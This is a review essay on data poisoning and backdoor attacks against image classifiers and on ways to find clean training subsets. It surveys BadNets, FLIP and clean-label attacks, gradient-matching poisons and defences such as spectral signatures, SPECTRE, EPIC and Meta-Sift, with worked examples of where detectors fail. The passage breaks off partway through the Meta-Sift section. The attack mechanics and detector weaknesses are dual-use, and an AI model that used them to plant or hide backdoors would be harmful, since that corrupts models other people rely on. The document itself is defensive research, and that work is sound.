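# Finding Clean Subsets in Poisoned Training Data: Methods, Guarantees, Speed and Limits

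## What a clean subset is for, and how pure it must be

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Whoever trains the model may not notice, because a well-made attack barely changes its behaviour on ordinary inputs. A clean subset is a part of the training data that contains no poisoned examples, or almost none. A defender may want a clean subset to train on, or a much smaller one as a trusted reference for another defence, and these two uses have quite different requirements. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues found the same for poisoning research as a whole in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers.

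Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, added copies of some stop signs with a small yellow square pasted on, and labelled the copies "speed limit". The model they trained on these pictures classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies, so it would have passed a routine test. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, the model labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

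The altered copies are poisoned examples, and their share of the data is the poison rate. The yellow square is the trigger. The model learned a backdoor, a rule that gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, and the 89.3% is the clean accuracy. Some attackers instead want to make the model worse at everything, or to make it get one particular picture wrong without a trigger.

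### What the attacker alters and what the defender sees

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks into those that alter only labels, only inputs, or both. This distinction matters a good deal for finding clean training examples.

The traffic-sign attack alters both, which makes it effective and also fairly easy to see. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong on its face. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how little it takes to find such examples. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and looked by eye at the 300 images whose labels the classifier found least plausible. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among them. (They needed 1,024 clean images to do it, which is the very thing a defender may not have.)

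An attacker who controls only the labels can still do harm. Relabeling some cats as dogs makes a model worse at recognizing cats, and a more refined attack called FLIP plants a working backdoor without changing any images. FLIP first trains models on a copy of the data that contains an ordinary backdoor, then works out which label changes on the original images would push a new model along the same training path. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 1,500 labels changed, 3% of the whole dataset, the new model assigned 99.7% of triggered images from the attacked class to the attacker's class, even though none of its training images contained the trigger.

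Both of these are dirty-label attacks, since the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. A clean-label attack alters only the inputs and leaves the labels correct. Turner and colleagues found that pasting a trigger onto correctly labelled images of birds barely works, because the model can recognise the bird without learning the trigger. They therefore distorted the images slightly, so that a person still sees a bird but the model has difficulty classifying it and relies on the trigger instead.

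The defender sees the images and their labels. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the defender does not know how many examples the attacker poisoned, which ones, what outcome the attacker wants, or which attack they used. In *SCR* (2026), a recent detection method, the defender does not even know whether any examples are poisoned. A usable method therefore has to be attack-agnostic, meaning that it runs the same way whatever the attack.

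Researchers make different assumptions about what else the defender has. Dey and Islam assume only the data and a public image model. *SCR*, like most defences, assumes that the defender also has a small set of labelled examples known to be clean, called the base set.

### Sifting and filtering

Neural Cleanse, a widely used defence, needs a base set of clean pictures to search for the trigger. It looks for a small pattern that pushes the model's output to one class when pasted onto those pictures. An unusually effective pattern is probably the trigger, and the defender can retrain the model to ignore it. Other defences use the base set to learn what normal data looks like, or as a small test set to measure which training examples help the model and which hurt it.

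Base sets are usually small. Han and colleagues list defences that assume 100 clean examples and others that assume 1,000, though one, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data by default, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. A defender with a trusted supplier can get the base set there, but one whose data all comes from the open internet, or from vendors who may not be honest, has to find it inside the poisoned data.

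Sifting means selecting examples that are very likely clean, without trying to find every clean one. It and filtering are often both called "sanitisation", but they are different tasks. Filtering removes suspect examples and keeps the rest, which must be large and varied enough to train a good model. Cinà and colleagues use "training data sanitization" in this second sense, for removing potentially harmful points before training.

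A sifter only has to find 1,000 clean images among 50,000, so it can skip every doubtful one, while a filter has to decide about all 50,000. Han and colleagues tested, in effect, whether a good sifter makes a good filter. They used Meta-Sift, a sifting method that Zeng and colleagues built in response to the findings reported below, to rank 50,000 images, and then deleted the 1,000 ranked lowest. Each training set held 500 poisoned images, and in the best of nine settings the deletion removed about 105 of them on average. Meta-Sift was designed only to get the top of its ranking right, and a ranking can apparently be excellent there and close to useless at the bottom.

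A filter that deletes enough data will stop most attacks, so its results mean little unless the amount deleted is also reported. Against one attack, Han and colleagues found two filters that both cut the attack success rate to 5%, but one discarded about 897 images on average and the other 20,174, or 40% of the dataset. Dey and Islam report a similar problem with SPECTRE, an established filter. It stops the FLIP attack, but on one pair of classes it deleted 20% of every class, while an alternative deleted 6% and left a model with higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate. They also found that some filters with better detection scores left worse models, and they conclude that the only fair test is to retrain on the data a filter keeps.

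Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, look for a clean subset that is informative enough to train on without containing every clean example. Leaving out doubtful examples lowers the risk of including poison, and many clean examples are redundant anyway.

### Purity, retention and the normalised corruption ratio

Three numbers describe a selected subset. Purity is the share of its examples that are clean. Retention is the share of all clean examples that it contains. The normalised corruption ratio, which Zeng and colleagues introduced, is the share of poison in the subset divided by the share that random selection would give.

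Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, of which 950 are clean and 50 are poisoned, so the poison rate is 5%. A sifter selects 100 images, one of which is poisoned. Purity is 99 out of 100, or 99%, and retention is 99 of the 950 clean images, or 10.4%. The subset is 1% poison, where a random one would be 5%, so the normalised corruption ratio is 1/5, or 20%. The table compares this sifter with a random draw and with a filter that deletes 100 images, 45 of them poisoned.

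| Subset | Images kept | Poisoned among them | Purity | Retention | Normalised corruption ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 100 | 5 (expected) | 95% | 10% | 100% |
| Sifted set | 100 | 1 | 99% | 10.4% | 20% |
| Filtered set | 900 | 5 | 99.4% | 94.2% | 11.1% |

The filtered set comes out ahead on all three measures but still contains five poisoned images. It may be good enough for training if the attack needs more than five to work. It is a poor source for a base set, because 100 images drawn from it at random are all clean only about 55% of the time.

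Normalising makes results comparable across attacks. A subset with 4% poison is a mediocre result if the attacker poisoned 5% of the data and a good one if the attacker poisoned 20%. A perfect selection scores 0%, and any score above 100% is worse than chance. At a 5% poison rate, a subset made up entirely of poison gets the maximum score of 2,000%.

A poison rate that is low across the whole dataset can also be very high in the class the attacker targets. An attacker who relabels 2,500 CIFAR-10 images as dogs has poisoned 5% of the dataset but about a third of the images labelled "dog". Many base sets take equal numbers from each class, so a random base set of 1,000 images would include 100 labelled "dog", about 33 of them poisoned.

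A random subset is unlikely to be clean unless it is small or the poison rate is very low. If a share *p* of the data is poisoned, *n* random examples are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% poison and 100 examples, this is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the expected number of poisoned examples is five. With 1,000 examples, the probability is effectively zero. Even 100 random examples have an even chance of all being clean only if the poison rate is below 0.7%.

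A random subset is more likely to be clean when poison is rarer, and some attacks need little poison. Han and colleagues cite work in which controlling 0.01% of a web-scale dataset would have been enough. At that rate, a random sample of 100 examples has a 99% chance of containing no poison, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance. But the defender does not know the rate and cannot tell whether a sample is clean by looking at it.

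### What a few poisoned examples do to a base set

All of this would matter less if defences worked with a slightly poisoned base set. Zeng and colleagues tested each of five defences twice, once with a clean base set and once with a known number of poisoned examples mixed in.

The frequency detector looks for poisoned images by their frequency spectrum. MNTD classifies whole models. It uses the base set to train hundreds of small models, half of them with backdoors, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove a backdoor from a finished model. MW-Net handles wrong labels by using the base set to set the weight of each training example. The attack was BadNets for the first four methods and random label changes in 20% of the dataset for MW-Net.

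| Defence | Poisoned examples in base set | What the figures measure | Chance or no defence | Clean base set | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images detected (higher is better) | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% |
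| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Clean accuracy (higher is better) | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image made a near-perfect detector perform worse than chance. Eight poisoned images in a thousand removed about four fifths of I-BAU's protection.

Zeng and colleagues offer an explanation for why poisoned images in the base set harm I-BAU more than Neural Cleanse. Both defences reconstruct the trigger, paste it onto some of the base set while keeping the correct labels, and train the model on the result so that it unlearns the link between trigger and class. A poisoned image in the base set teaches the model that link again. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images, so it has fewer correctly labelled examples of the trigger to counteract the poisoned ones.

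Only one of the five defences, I-BAU, failed with less than 1% poison in its base set (0.8%), although Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that all five deteriorate dramatically below 1%, and Han and colleagues repeat this. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, which is close enough to the claim. Neural Cleanse had 3% poison in its base set. MW-Net had 20% of its base set mislabelled, and it still did almost 12 percentage points better than no defence and kept more than half of its benefit.

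How pure a base set must be depends on what it is for. Finding backdoors seems to require a set that is very close to 100% clean, but a fair amount of contamination is tolerable when the goal is to cope with random label errors. Little more can be concluded from the experiment, because it tested each defence at only one level of contamination. Neural Cleanse, for example, might start to fail at five poisoned examples or only at 25.

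The most striking figure in the table, the 3.11% detection rate against BadNets with one poisoned image in the base set, is probably also the least stable. In a later test, Zeng and colleagues gave the frequency detector base sets drawn at random from data with 5% poison, which should put about five poisoned images in each hundred. The detector then caught 44.88% of the BadNets images, far more than it had with only one poisoned image in the base set. Across five attacks, the detection rate ranged from 0.23% to 53.42%. The detector is useless in nearly all of these cases, so the practical lesson still holds, but the 3.11% figure does not measure the effect of one poisoned image in general.

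I-BAU's results were more consistent. With randomly drawn base sets, it left attack success rates at 93% to 99% on five attacks, almost the same as with no defence.

### Whether people can pick out the clean examples

The traditional way to get a clean subset is to have someone inspect the data. A person can check a few hundred images in an afternoon, and Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tended to treat human inspection as the last line of defence.

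They tested this with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They built one dataset for each of 16 attacks, each containing 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. Three annotators inspected each dataset, and each annotator inspected only one. They saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

The annotators caught most of the poisoned images when labels were wrong. They caught 91.67% in the attack that altered only labels, and an average of 89.2% across ten attacks that altered both labels and inputs. They caught less than 14% on the five attacks that altered only inputs, where flagging one image in ten at random would catch about 10%. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned.

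At these rates, if a defender keeps every image that an annotator passes as clean, about 818 of the 900 clean images survive, assuming the false-alarm rate is the same for every kind of attack. If the attack altered only inputs, about 86 poisoned images also survive, so the poison share falls only from 10% to 9.5%, a normalised corruption ratio of about 95%. If the attack altered both labels and inputs, about 11 poisoned images survive and the poison share falls to 1.3%, a ratio of 13%. That is a real improvement, but the subset is still dirtier than the base sets that made I-BAU and MNTD fail. A hundred images drawn from it would all be clean only about one time in four.

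The study has two limits. Three of the five input-only attacks were variants of Narcissus, an attack by some of the same researchers, so the 86% figure depends heavily on one design. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels on a side, so even a clean image can look suspicious, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that people might well do better with larger pictures.

A more recent test suggests that small image size is not the only reason people miss poisoned images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told 20 participants what triggers tend to look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked which one was poisoned. They used 200 groups from each of three datasets. Participants picked the wrong image 80.78% of the time on small CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on higher-resolution ImageNet pictures and 79.45% on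 higher-resolution photographs of cars. Someone guessing at random would be wrong 80% of the time. But the test covered only one attack, which its designers had optimised to be invisible in AI-generated images, so it doesn't show how well people would spot older, cruder triggers in large photographs.

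## Scoring examples as outliers

The oldest automatic way to look for clean examples, which comes from statistics, is to give each training example an outlier score that measures how unusual it is. A filter deletes the examples with the highest scores, and a sifter keeps those with the lowest. Both rely on poisoned examples looking more unusual than clean ones. Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2022, and their inventors mostly intended them for filtering.

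### Distance to the class mean

The simplest score is the distance between an example and the average of its class. The defender can average all the images labelled "frog" pixel by pixel and measure each image's distance from that average. But two photographs of the same frog can differ in almost every pixel, so most methods compare features instead. Features are the numbers that a late layer of a neural network computes from an image, and they are usually similar for images of the same kind of object.

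*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) tested distance in feature space as a defense against a clean-label attack called feature collision. To make a model label one photograph of an airplane as a frog, an attacker might slightly alter 50 pictures of frogs so that they still look like frogs but their features are close to the airplane's. When a model is trained on these pictures, the region of feature space it classifies as "frog" expands to include them, and the airplane with them.

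Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 poisoned images and deleted the 1% of each class that lay farthest from the class average. This removed 395 of the 800 poisoned images. Presumably many of the others were no farther from the average than the most unusual clean images. Poisoned images can also distort the average because it includes them, and in a small class a few are enough to pull it towards them.

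### Agreement with the nearest neighbours

Peri and colleagues' own method, Deep k-NN, uses labels as well as distances. For each training image, it finds the *k* images with the most similar features, whatever their labels, and deletes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. For example, if a poisoned image labelled "frog" has features similar to those of airplane images, most of its neighbours will be labelled "airplane", so the method will delete it.

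Deep k-NN worked far better than filtering by distance to the average. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. A related attack, convex polytope, surrounds the target with poisoned images. Both methods removed nearly all of these (510 and 509 of 510), but Deep k-NN also deleted 4.3% of the clean images, and the distance filter deleted 9.1%.

If *k* is small, poisoned images in a tight cluster can make up most of one another's neighbours, so they all pass. If *k* is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they can no longer form a majority. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the size of the largest class. Much larger values start to delete clean images, because too many of their neighbours then come from other classes. Deep k-NN also does worse when the poisoned images sit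 among a class that is much smaller than the others, but duplicating the images in small classes fixes this.

In both experiments, however, the network that computed the features had been trained on clean data, including 48,000 clean images in the second. A defender with that much clean data doesn't need to search for a base set. Deep k-NN also depends on poisoned images being among images of another class, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well against attacks that don't put them there.

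### Spectral signatures

Images with a backdoor trigger all share that trigger, so their features should differ from those of clean images in a common direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) built a filter on this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*.

The defender trains a model on all the data, poison included. For each class, they collect the features of its images and subtract the class average. They then find the direction along which these centred features vary most, which is the top singular vector *v* of the matrix of centred features. An image's score is its squared projection on that direction, ((*h* − *m*) · *v*)², where *h* is the image's features and *m* is the class average. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images in each class, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned images they expect, and trains a new model on the rest. The method therefore needs a guess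 at the poison rate, so it is not fully attack-agnostic.

A class of ten images with two features, eight clean and two poisoned, shows when this works. Two clean images lie at each of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and both poisoned images lie at (0, 10). The class average is (0, 2). After centring, the squared distances add up to 4 horizontally and 164 vertically, so the top direction is vertical. The poisoned images each score 8² = 64, and no clean image scores more than 9. Deleting the three highest-scoring images removes both poisoned ones.

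Now suppose that the clean images vary a lot in a way unrelated to the attack, such as background brightness. Four of them lie at (±10, 0) instead of (±1, 0), and everything else stays the same. The horizontal total is now 400 and the vertical total is still 164, so the top direction is horizontal. The four clean images with unusual backgrounds score 100 each, and the poisoned images score 0.

| Images | Position, compact class | Score | Position, stretched class | Score | Score after rescaling |
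|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (±1, 0) | 4 | (±10, 0) | 100 | 0 |
| 4 clean | (0, ±1) | 1 or 9 | (0, ±1) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 poisoned | (0, 10) | 64 | (0, 10) | 0 | 200 |

A filter that deletes the top three images in the stretched class deletes three clean ones, and the poison share rises from 20% to 29%. A sifter that keeps the six lowest scores gets four clean images and both poisoned ones. Its subset is 33% poison, a normalised corruption ratio of 167%. (The last column anticipates a remedy described below.)

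In general, if a share ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages lie a distance *d* apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance in the direction between them. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, while natural variation contributes 40 in the horizontal direction. At a poison rate of 1%, the same poisoned images would add only about 1, so the method has most trouble when poison is rare. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if *d* is at least √(6/ε) times the largest standard deviation within either group. This is about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and 24 at 1%, although they did not try to find the smallest distance that would work.

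On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. The filter often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained models were almost free of the backdoor. It did worse when the original model had learned the backdoor less well. With 250 poisoned images, it missed 57 when the attack success rate before filtering was 74%, 24 when it was 83%, and almost none when it was above 95%. Tran and colleagues reported results from the network layer where the filter removed the most poisoned images. A defender can't choose a layer that way, but Tran and colleagues say that many of the later layers worked.

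### Allowing for natural variation

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that real data often resembles the stretched class. They used a one-pixel trigger and varied only the number of poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral filter cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate barely changed, from 89% to 88%. With 125, the rate rose from 63% to 83% because the filter had deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in.

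SPECTRE addresses this by rescaling the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the stretched class above, the clean images have a standard deviation of about 7.1 horizontally and 0.71 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes vertical the top direction. The poisoned images then score 200, while no clean image scores more than 2.

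The defender doesn't know which images are clean and so can't measure their spread. The spread of the whole class is a poor substitute, because the poison inflates it in the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which approximates the mean and covariance of the clean data even when some of the data is bad. In one of Hayase and colleagues' tests with 250 poisoned images, the method found 131 with no rescaling, 203 with ordinary rescaling and 249 with robust rescaling.

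A robust estimate in all 4,096 feature dimensions would need far more than the 5,000 images in a class, so SPECTRE first cuts the features down to a smaller number of dimensions, which it chooses automatically. It also replaces the squared projection with a score adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). This score counts every direction but gives exponentially more weight to those where the rescaled data still varies too much. Depending on the attack, the poison can stand out in only a few directions or in many. The combined score works better across both cases than the top direction alone, which works badly when there are many, or total distance from the centre, which works badly when there are few. In one test with two triggers and 250 poisoned images, deleting by the top direction alone left 97 of them in the data, deleting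 by total distance left 69, and deleting by the combined score left 30.

SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% or less in all 15 of Hayase and colleagues' tests with pixel and wave-pattern triggers. It also found every poisoned image in nine tests of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, while the plain spectral filter found none in four of those tests. Hayase and colleagues gave each filter the expected number of poisoned images, though they report that the exact number deleted makes little difference.

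Both methods have done worse in tests by other researchers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the plain spectral filter on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The filter was run only on the class containing the poisoned images and flagged the 15% with the highest scores. Flagging 15% at random would catch about 15 of the 100 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the filter caught none. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data, small synthetic training sets that stand in for large real ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on pictures of house numbers, but its accuracy never rose above 50% on STL10, another image collection. Dey and Islam's 2026 tests, described earlier, showed that SPECTRE can also delete a lot of clean data.

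People still use the spectral score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of code, where a poison rate of 1% was enough for a 100% attack success rate. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it as one part of a defence for federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a model without sharing their data.

### Influence and gradients

The scores so far depend on where an example lies, but others measure its effect on the model. An influence function estimates how much a model's loss, its error on some set of examples, would change if one training example were removed. Self-influence applies this to the training loss. The hope is that a mislabeled example stands out because little else in the data supports its label.

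An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, and some attackers use gradients to design their poison. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack called gradient matching. The attacker picks one target image and a wrong label for it, then makes tiny changes to correctly labelled training images until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Training on the altered images then has much the same effect as training on the target with the wrong label, even though the target isn't in the training data.

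Geiping and colleagues tested whether outlier removal could find these images. On CIFAR-10, deleting the 10% of images with the highest scores removed an average of 248 poisoned images over six runs, compared with 200 expected from random deletion. Deleting 20% removed 467, compared with 400 at random. These counts fit a class of 5,000 images with 2,000 of them poisoned. If so, the first filter lowered the poison share from 40% to 38.9%, a normalised corruption ratio of 97%. The test was hard because poisoned images that make up 40% of a class are hardly outliers. But Geiping and colleagues also found that the poisoned images lay at much the same distances from the class average as clean ones, so the filter might not have done much better at a lower poison rate.

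In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) re-tested two older filters on the same attack, with 1% of the dataset poisoned, and both weakened it. In a short training run of 40 epochs (passes through the data), the attack succeeded 25% of the time with no defence, 21% with Deep k-NN and 17% with spectral signatures. In a full run of 200 epochs, spectral signatures cut the success rate from 45% to 10%.

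Yang and colleagues' own method, EPIC, starts from the finding that most poisoned images have no effect. When the model was trained from scratch, the smallest group they found that could make the attack work was only 8% of the poisoned images. The attacker can change each image only slightly, and for most images that can't bring the gradient close enough to the target's.

The few images that matter have unusual gradients. During training, each one's gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. They start from different images and take different paths, so for a while they resemble neither their class nor one another. EPIC looks for this isolation:

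1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images, together 10% to 30% of the data, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some representative.
3. Assign every image to its closest representative.
4. Delete each representative that has no image assigned to it other than itself.
5. Train for a few more epochs and repeat.

EPIC saves time by comparing only the gradients at the network's last layer. With representatives set at 10% of the data, it lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% and clean accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. At 30%, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 87.1%. EPIC also lowered the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack built on gradient matching, from 79% to 12%.

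EPIC can stop an attack without removing every poisoned image. If 500 images are poisoned and 40 of them do the damage, deleting those 40 stops the attack and leaves 460 poisoned images in the data. Those images don't harm the model being trained, but they make the remaining data unsuitable as a clean base set, and they might do harm if another defence used them for a different purpose.

### From removing poison to picking clean examples

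The same gap appears with backdoors. In Tran and colleagues' worst case, the class held 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones. Their filter deleted 375 images, 193 of them poisoned, and the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%. The remaining 57 poisoned images were too few to plant the backdoor but still made up 1.2% of the class. A random sample of 100 images from the filtered class would be entirely clean only about 31% of the time.

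A defender could try to improve on this by keeping the lowest-scoring examples instead of drawing at random. But a low score can be weak evidence that an example is clean, even if a high score is good evidence of poison. In spectral scoring, a low score means only that an image is average in one direction, which is also true of a poisoned image whose trigger barely affects its features.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by using five scores to pick 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the 100 with the lowest scores in each class, under 12 attacks. The attacks poisoned either 10% to 33% of one class or 20% of the whole dataset. Two of the scores measure an image's distance from a class centre. One uses the pixel distance from the class average, and the other uses the distance from a typical image that the defender reconstructs from the trained model. The third and fourth are the spectral score and self-influence.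 The fifth, early loss, flags examples that the model fits quickly.

The table gives normalised corruption ratios (100% is chance). For attacks on a single class, the ratios refer to the 100 images picked from that class. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack.

| Score | BadNets | Narcissus | Targeted label changes | Best of 12 attacks | Worst of 12 attacks | Attacks with a result worse than chance |
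|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pixel average | 111% | 100% | 48% | 3% | 111% | 2 |
| Distance to reconstructed image | 114% | 1,000% | 40% | 6% | 1,000% | 7 |
| Spectral | 72% | 60% | 104% | 20% | 167% | 3 |
| Early loss | 99% | 180% | 186% | 69% | 733% | 6 |
| Self-influence | 89% | 117% | 168% | 0% | 168% | 7 |

Of the 60 results, 25 were worse than chance and only one, for self-influence against a clean-label backdoor, was perfect. No score did well consistently, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has no way to choose the right one. Zeng and colleagues were comparing these scores with their own method, and they used the spectral score for a task it wasn't designed for, but the failures are too large and too common for these two facts to explain.

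The worst result is 1,000%, for Narcissus and the reconstructed image. All 100 images picked from the class were poisoned, although only 10% of the class was. This is probably because the model had learned the trigger as the most typical feature of the class. The reconstructed image would then contain something like the trigger, and the poisoned images would lie closest to that image.

Distance to the pixel average, the crudest of the five, did worse than chance least often. This seems to have been partly luck, because when Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, distance to the pixel average did worse than chance in 14 of 27 tests.

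Even the better results leave far too many poisoned images for a base set. The spectral score did best against BadNets, but 24 of the 100 images it picked from the attacked class were poisoned. That puts 24 poisoned images in a base set of 1,000, three times as many as it took to ruin I-BAU.

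## Splitting the data so that a model trained on one part fails on the other

Outlier scores judge each example separately, and many of them use a model that has already trained on the poison. Zeng and colleagues found these scores unreliable and built Meta-Sift, which searches for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because it hasn't learned to associate the trigger with the wrong label. If the search succeeds, all the poison is in the part the model wasn't trained on.

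This idea isn't specific to any trigger or target class. Zeng and colleagues argue that poisoned examples come from a somewhat different distribution than clean ones, whatever the attacker altered. Models generally do worse on data that differs from their training data. The size of the drop depends on the attack, so Meta-Sift's results also vary between attacks.

### The objective

Zeng and colleagues write the search as two nested optimisation problems. Let *D* be the dataset and *B* the part used for training.

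- Inner problem: find the model parameters θ(*B*) that minimise the total loss on *B*.
- Outer problem: choose *B* to maximise the total loss of that model on the rest of *D*.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an image's label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4 if it is 2%.

*B* must contain the same number of images from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the dataset, where ε is an upper bound on the poison rate. Zeng and colleagues assume only that poisoned images are a minority, so they set ε to 0.5 and train on at least half of the data.

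Without the first constraint, the search could hold out an entire class, and the model would fail on it because it had never seen that label. Without the second, the search could train on almost nothing, since a model that has learned nothing has a high loss everywhere. It could also train on the poisoned images and hold out the clean ones, because a model trained only on poisoned images does badly on clean ones too. As long as most images are clean, a training part with at least half of the data can't be all poison.

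### A ten-image example

Suppose a dataset has ten images, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog". All five labelled "cat" are cats. Of the five labelled "dog", three are dogs and two are cats that the attacker has relabelled and marked with a yellow square. The defender sets ε to 0.4 and so must train on at least six images, three from each class. The table shows three ways to hold out two images from each class, with invented losses.

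| Held out from the "dog" images | Loss on these two | Loss on the two held-out cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisoned images | 4.0 + 4.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 | 8.2 |
| One poisoned image and one dog | 0.7 + 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Two dogs | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the model trains on three dogs and three cats. It classifies a cat with a yellow square as a cat, so the label "dog" gives a high loss. In the second row, one poisoned image is still in the training part, and the model learns from it that a yellow square means "dog". The other poisoned image fits that rule, so its loss is low. The total therefore only becomes large when the search holds out both poisoned images. In the third row, the model has only one real dog to learn from and does worse on the other two, but still much better than on the mislabelled cats in the first row. The first division has by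 far the highest total loss, and its training part is clean.

Suppose two of the three dogs are hairless, and a model trained without hairless dogs has a loss of 3.0 on each. Holding out the two hairless dogs then gives a total of 6.4, which is much closer to the total for the correct division, but the correct division still scores better.

A clean-label attack can reverse the result. Suppose the two poisoned images are slightly distorted pictures of real dogs. A model trained without them still labels them correctly fairly often, so the loss on each is only 0.9. Holding them out gives a total loss of 2.0, while holding out the hairless dogs gives 6.4. The division with the highest loss therefore trains on both poisoned images and discards two good pictures of dogs.

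The objective can't distinguish poison from rare clean examples, because a model trained on the rest of the data does badly on both. *Improving Generalization via Meta Learning on Hard Samples* (Jain, 2024) uses a similar search on unpoisoned data. One network, called the splitter, finds the examples that are hardest for the model, and a second network adjusts the training weights so that the model does better on them. The splitter holds these examples out because they are useful.

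Discarding rare examples is less of a problem for a sifter than for a filter. If a class has 5,000 images, of which 500 are poisoned and 500 are unusual, a held-out part of up to half the class can contain all of them. A loose bound on the poison rate therefore tends to increase purity and reduce retention. A sifter fails only when rare clean images are held out in place of poisoned ones.

### From divisions to weights

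In the ten-image example, there are 100 ways to hold out two images from each class, and a defender could train a model for each. With 50,000 images there are too many splits to do this, so Zeng and colleagues give each image a weight *w* between 0 and 1 instead of either training on it or holding it out. The inner problem minimises the sum of *w* × loss, and the outer problem maximises the sum of (1 − *w*) × loss. An image with a weight of 0.8 counts 80% towards training and 20% towards the held-out part. The weights can change gradually, so the defender can adjust them using gradients.

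That still leaves 50,000 weights to adjust. Meta-Sift instead trains a small neural network, with 100 nodes, that takes only an image's loss as input and returns a weight. MW-Net trains a similar network but needs a base set.

The network's only input is the loss, so two images with the same loss get the same weight, however different they look. If the weight falls steadily as the loss rises, a sifter ranks images by their loss, and the result depends on how the underlying model was trained. The early-loss score does the opposite and flags images with a low loss. Against random label changes, it picked a subset that was about 90% poison, presumably because models are slow to fit wrong labels.

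With the small network, Zeng and colleagues also replace the explicit constraints on the size of the training part with two rules of thumb. To keep most images in the training part, they start with all the weights close to 1 and stop after one pass through the data, before many weights have fallen. They then take the same number of top-weighted images from each class.

This means the algorithm never uses ε, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate. But Meta-Sift doesn't solve the problem that motivates it. It starts with every image in the training part and moves only a short way towards a solution. It has to stop early because, without a size constraint, optimizing the outer objective further would eventually push images out of the training part whether or not they were poisoned.

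### Training one sifter

A sifter consists of an image classifier and a weight network. Training starts with a single warm-up pass through the whole poisoned dataset, with every weight set to 1, to produce a half-trained classifier. In the guide to their released code, Zeng and colleagues recommend a warm-up that brings accuracy to about 50% on GTSRB, a set of 39,209 traffic-sign images on which a fully trained model exceeds 90%.

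The sifter then goes through the data once more in small batches, with four steps for each batch:

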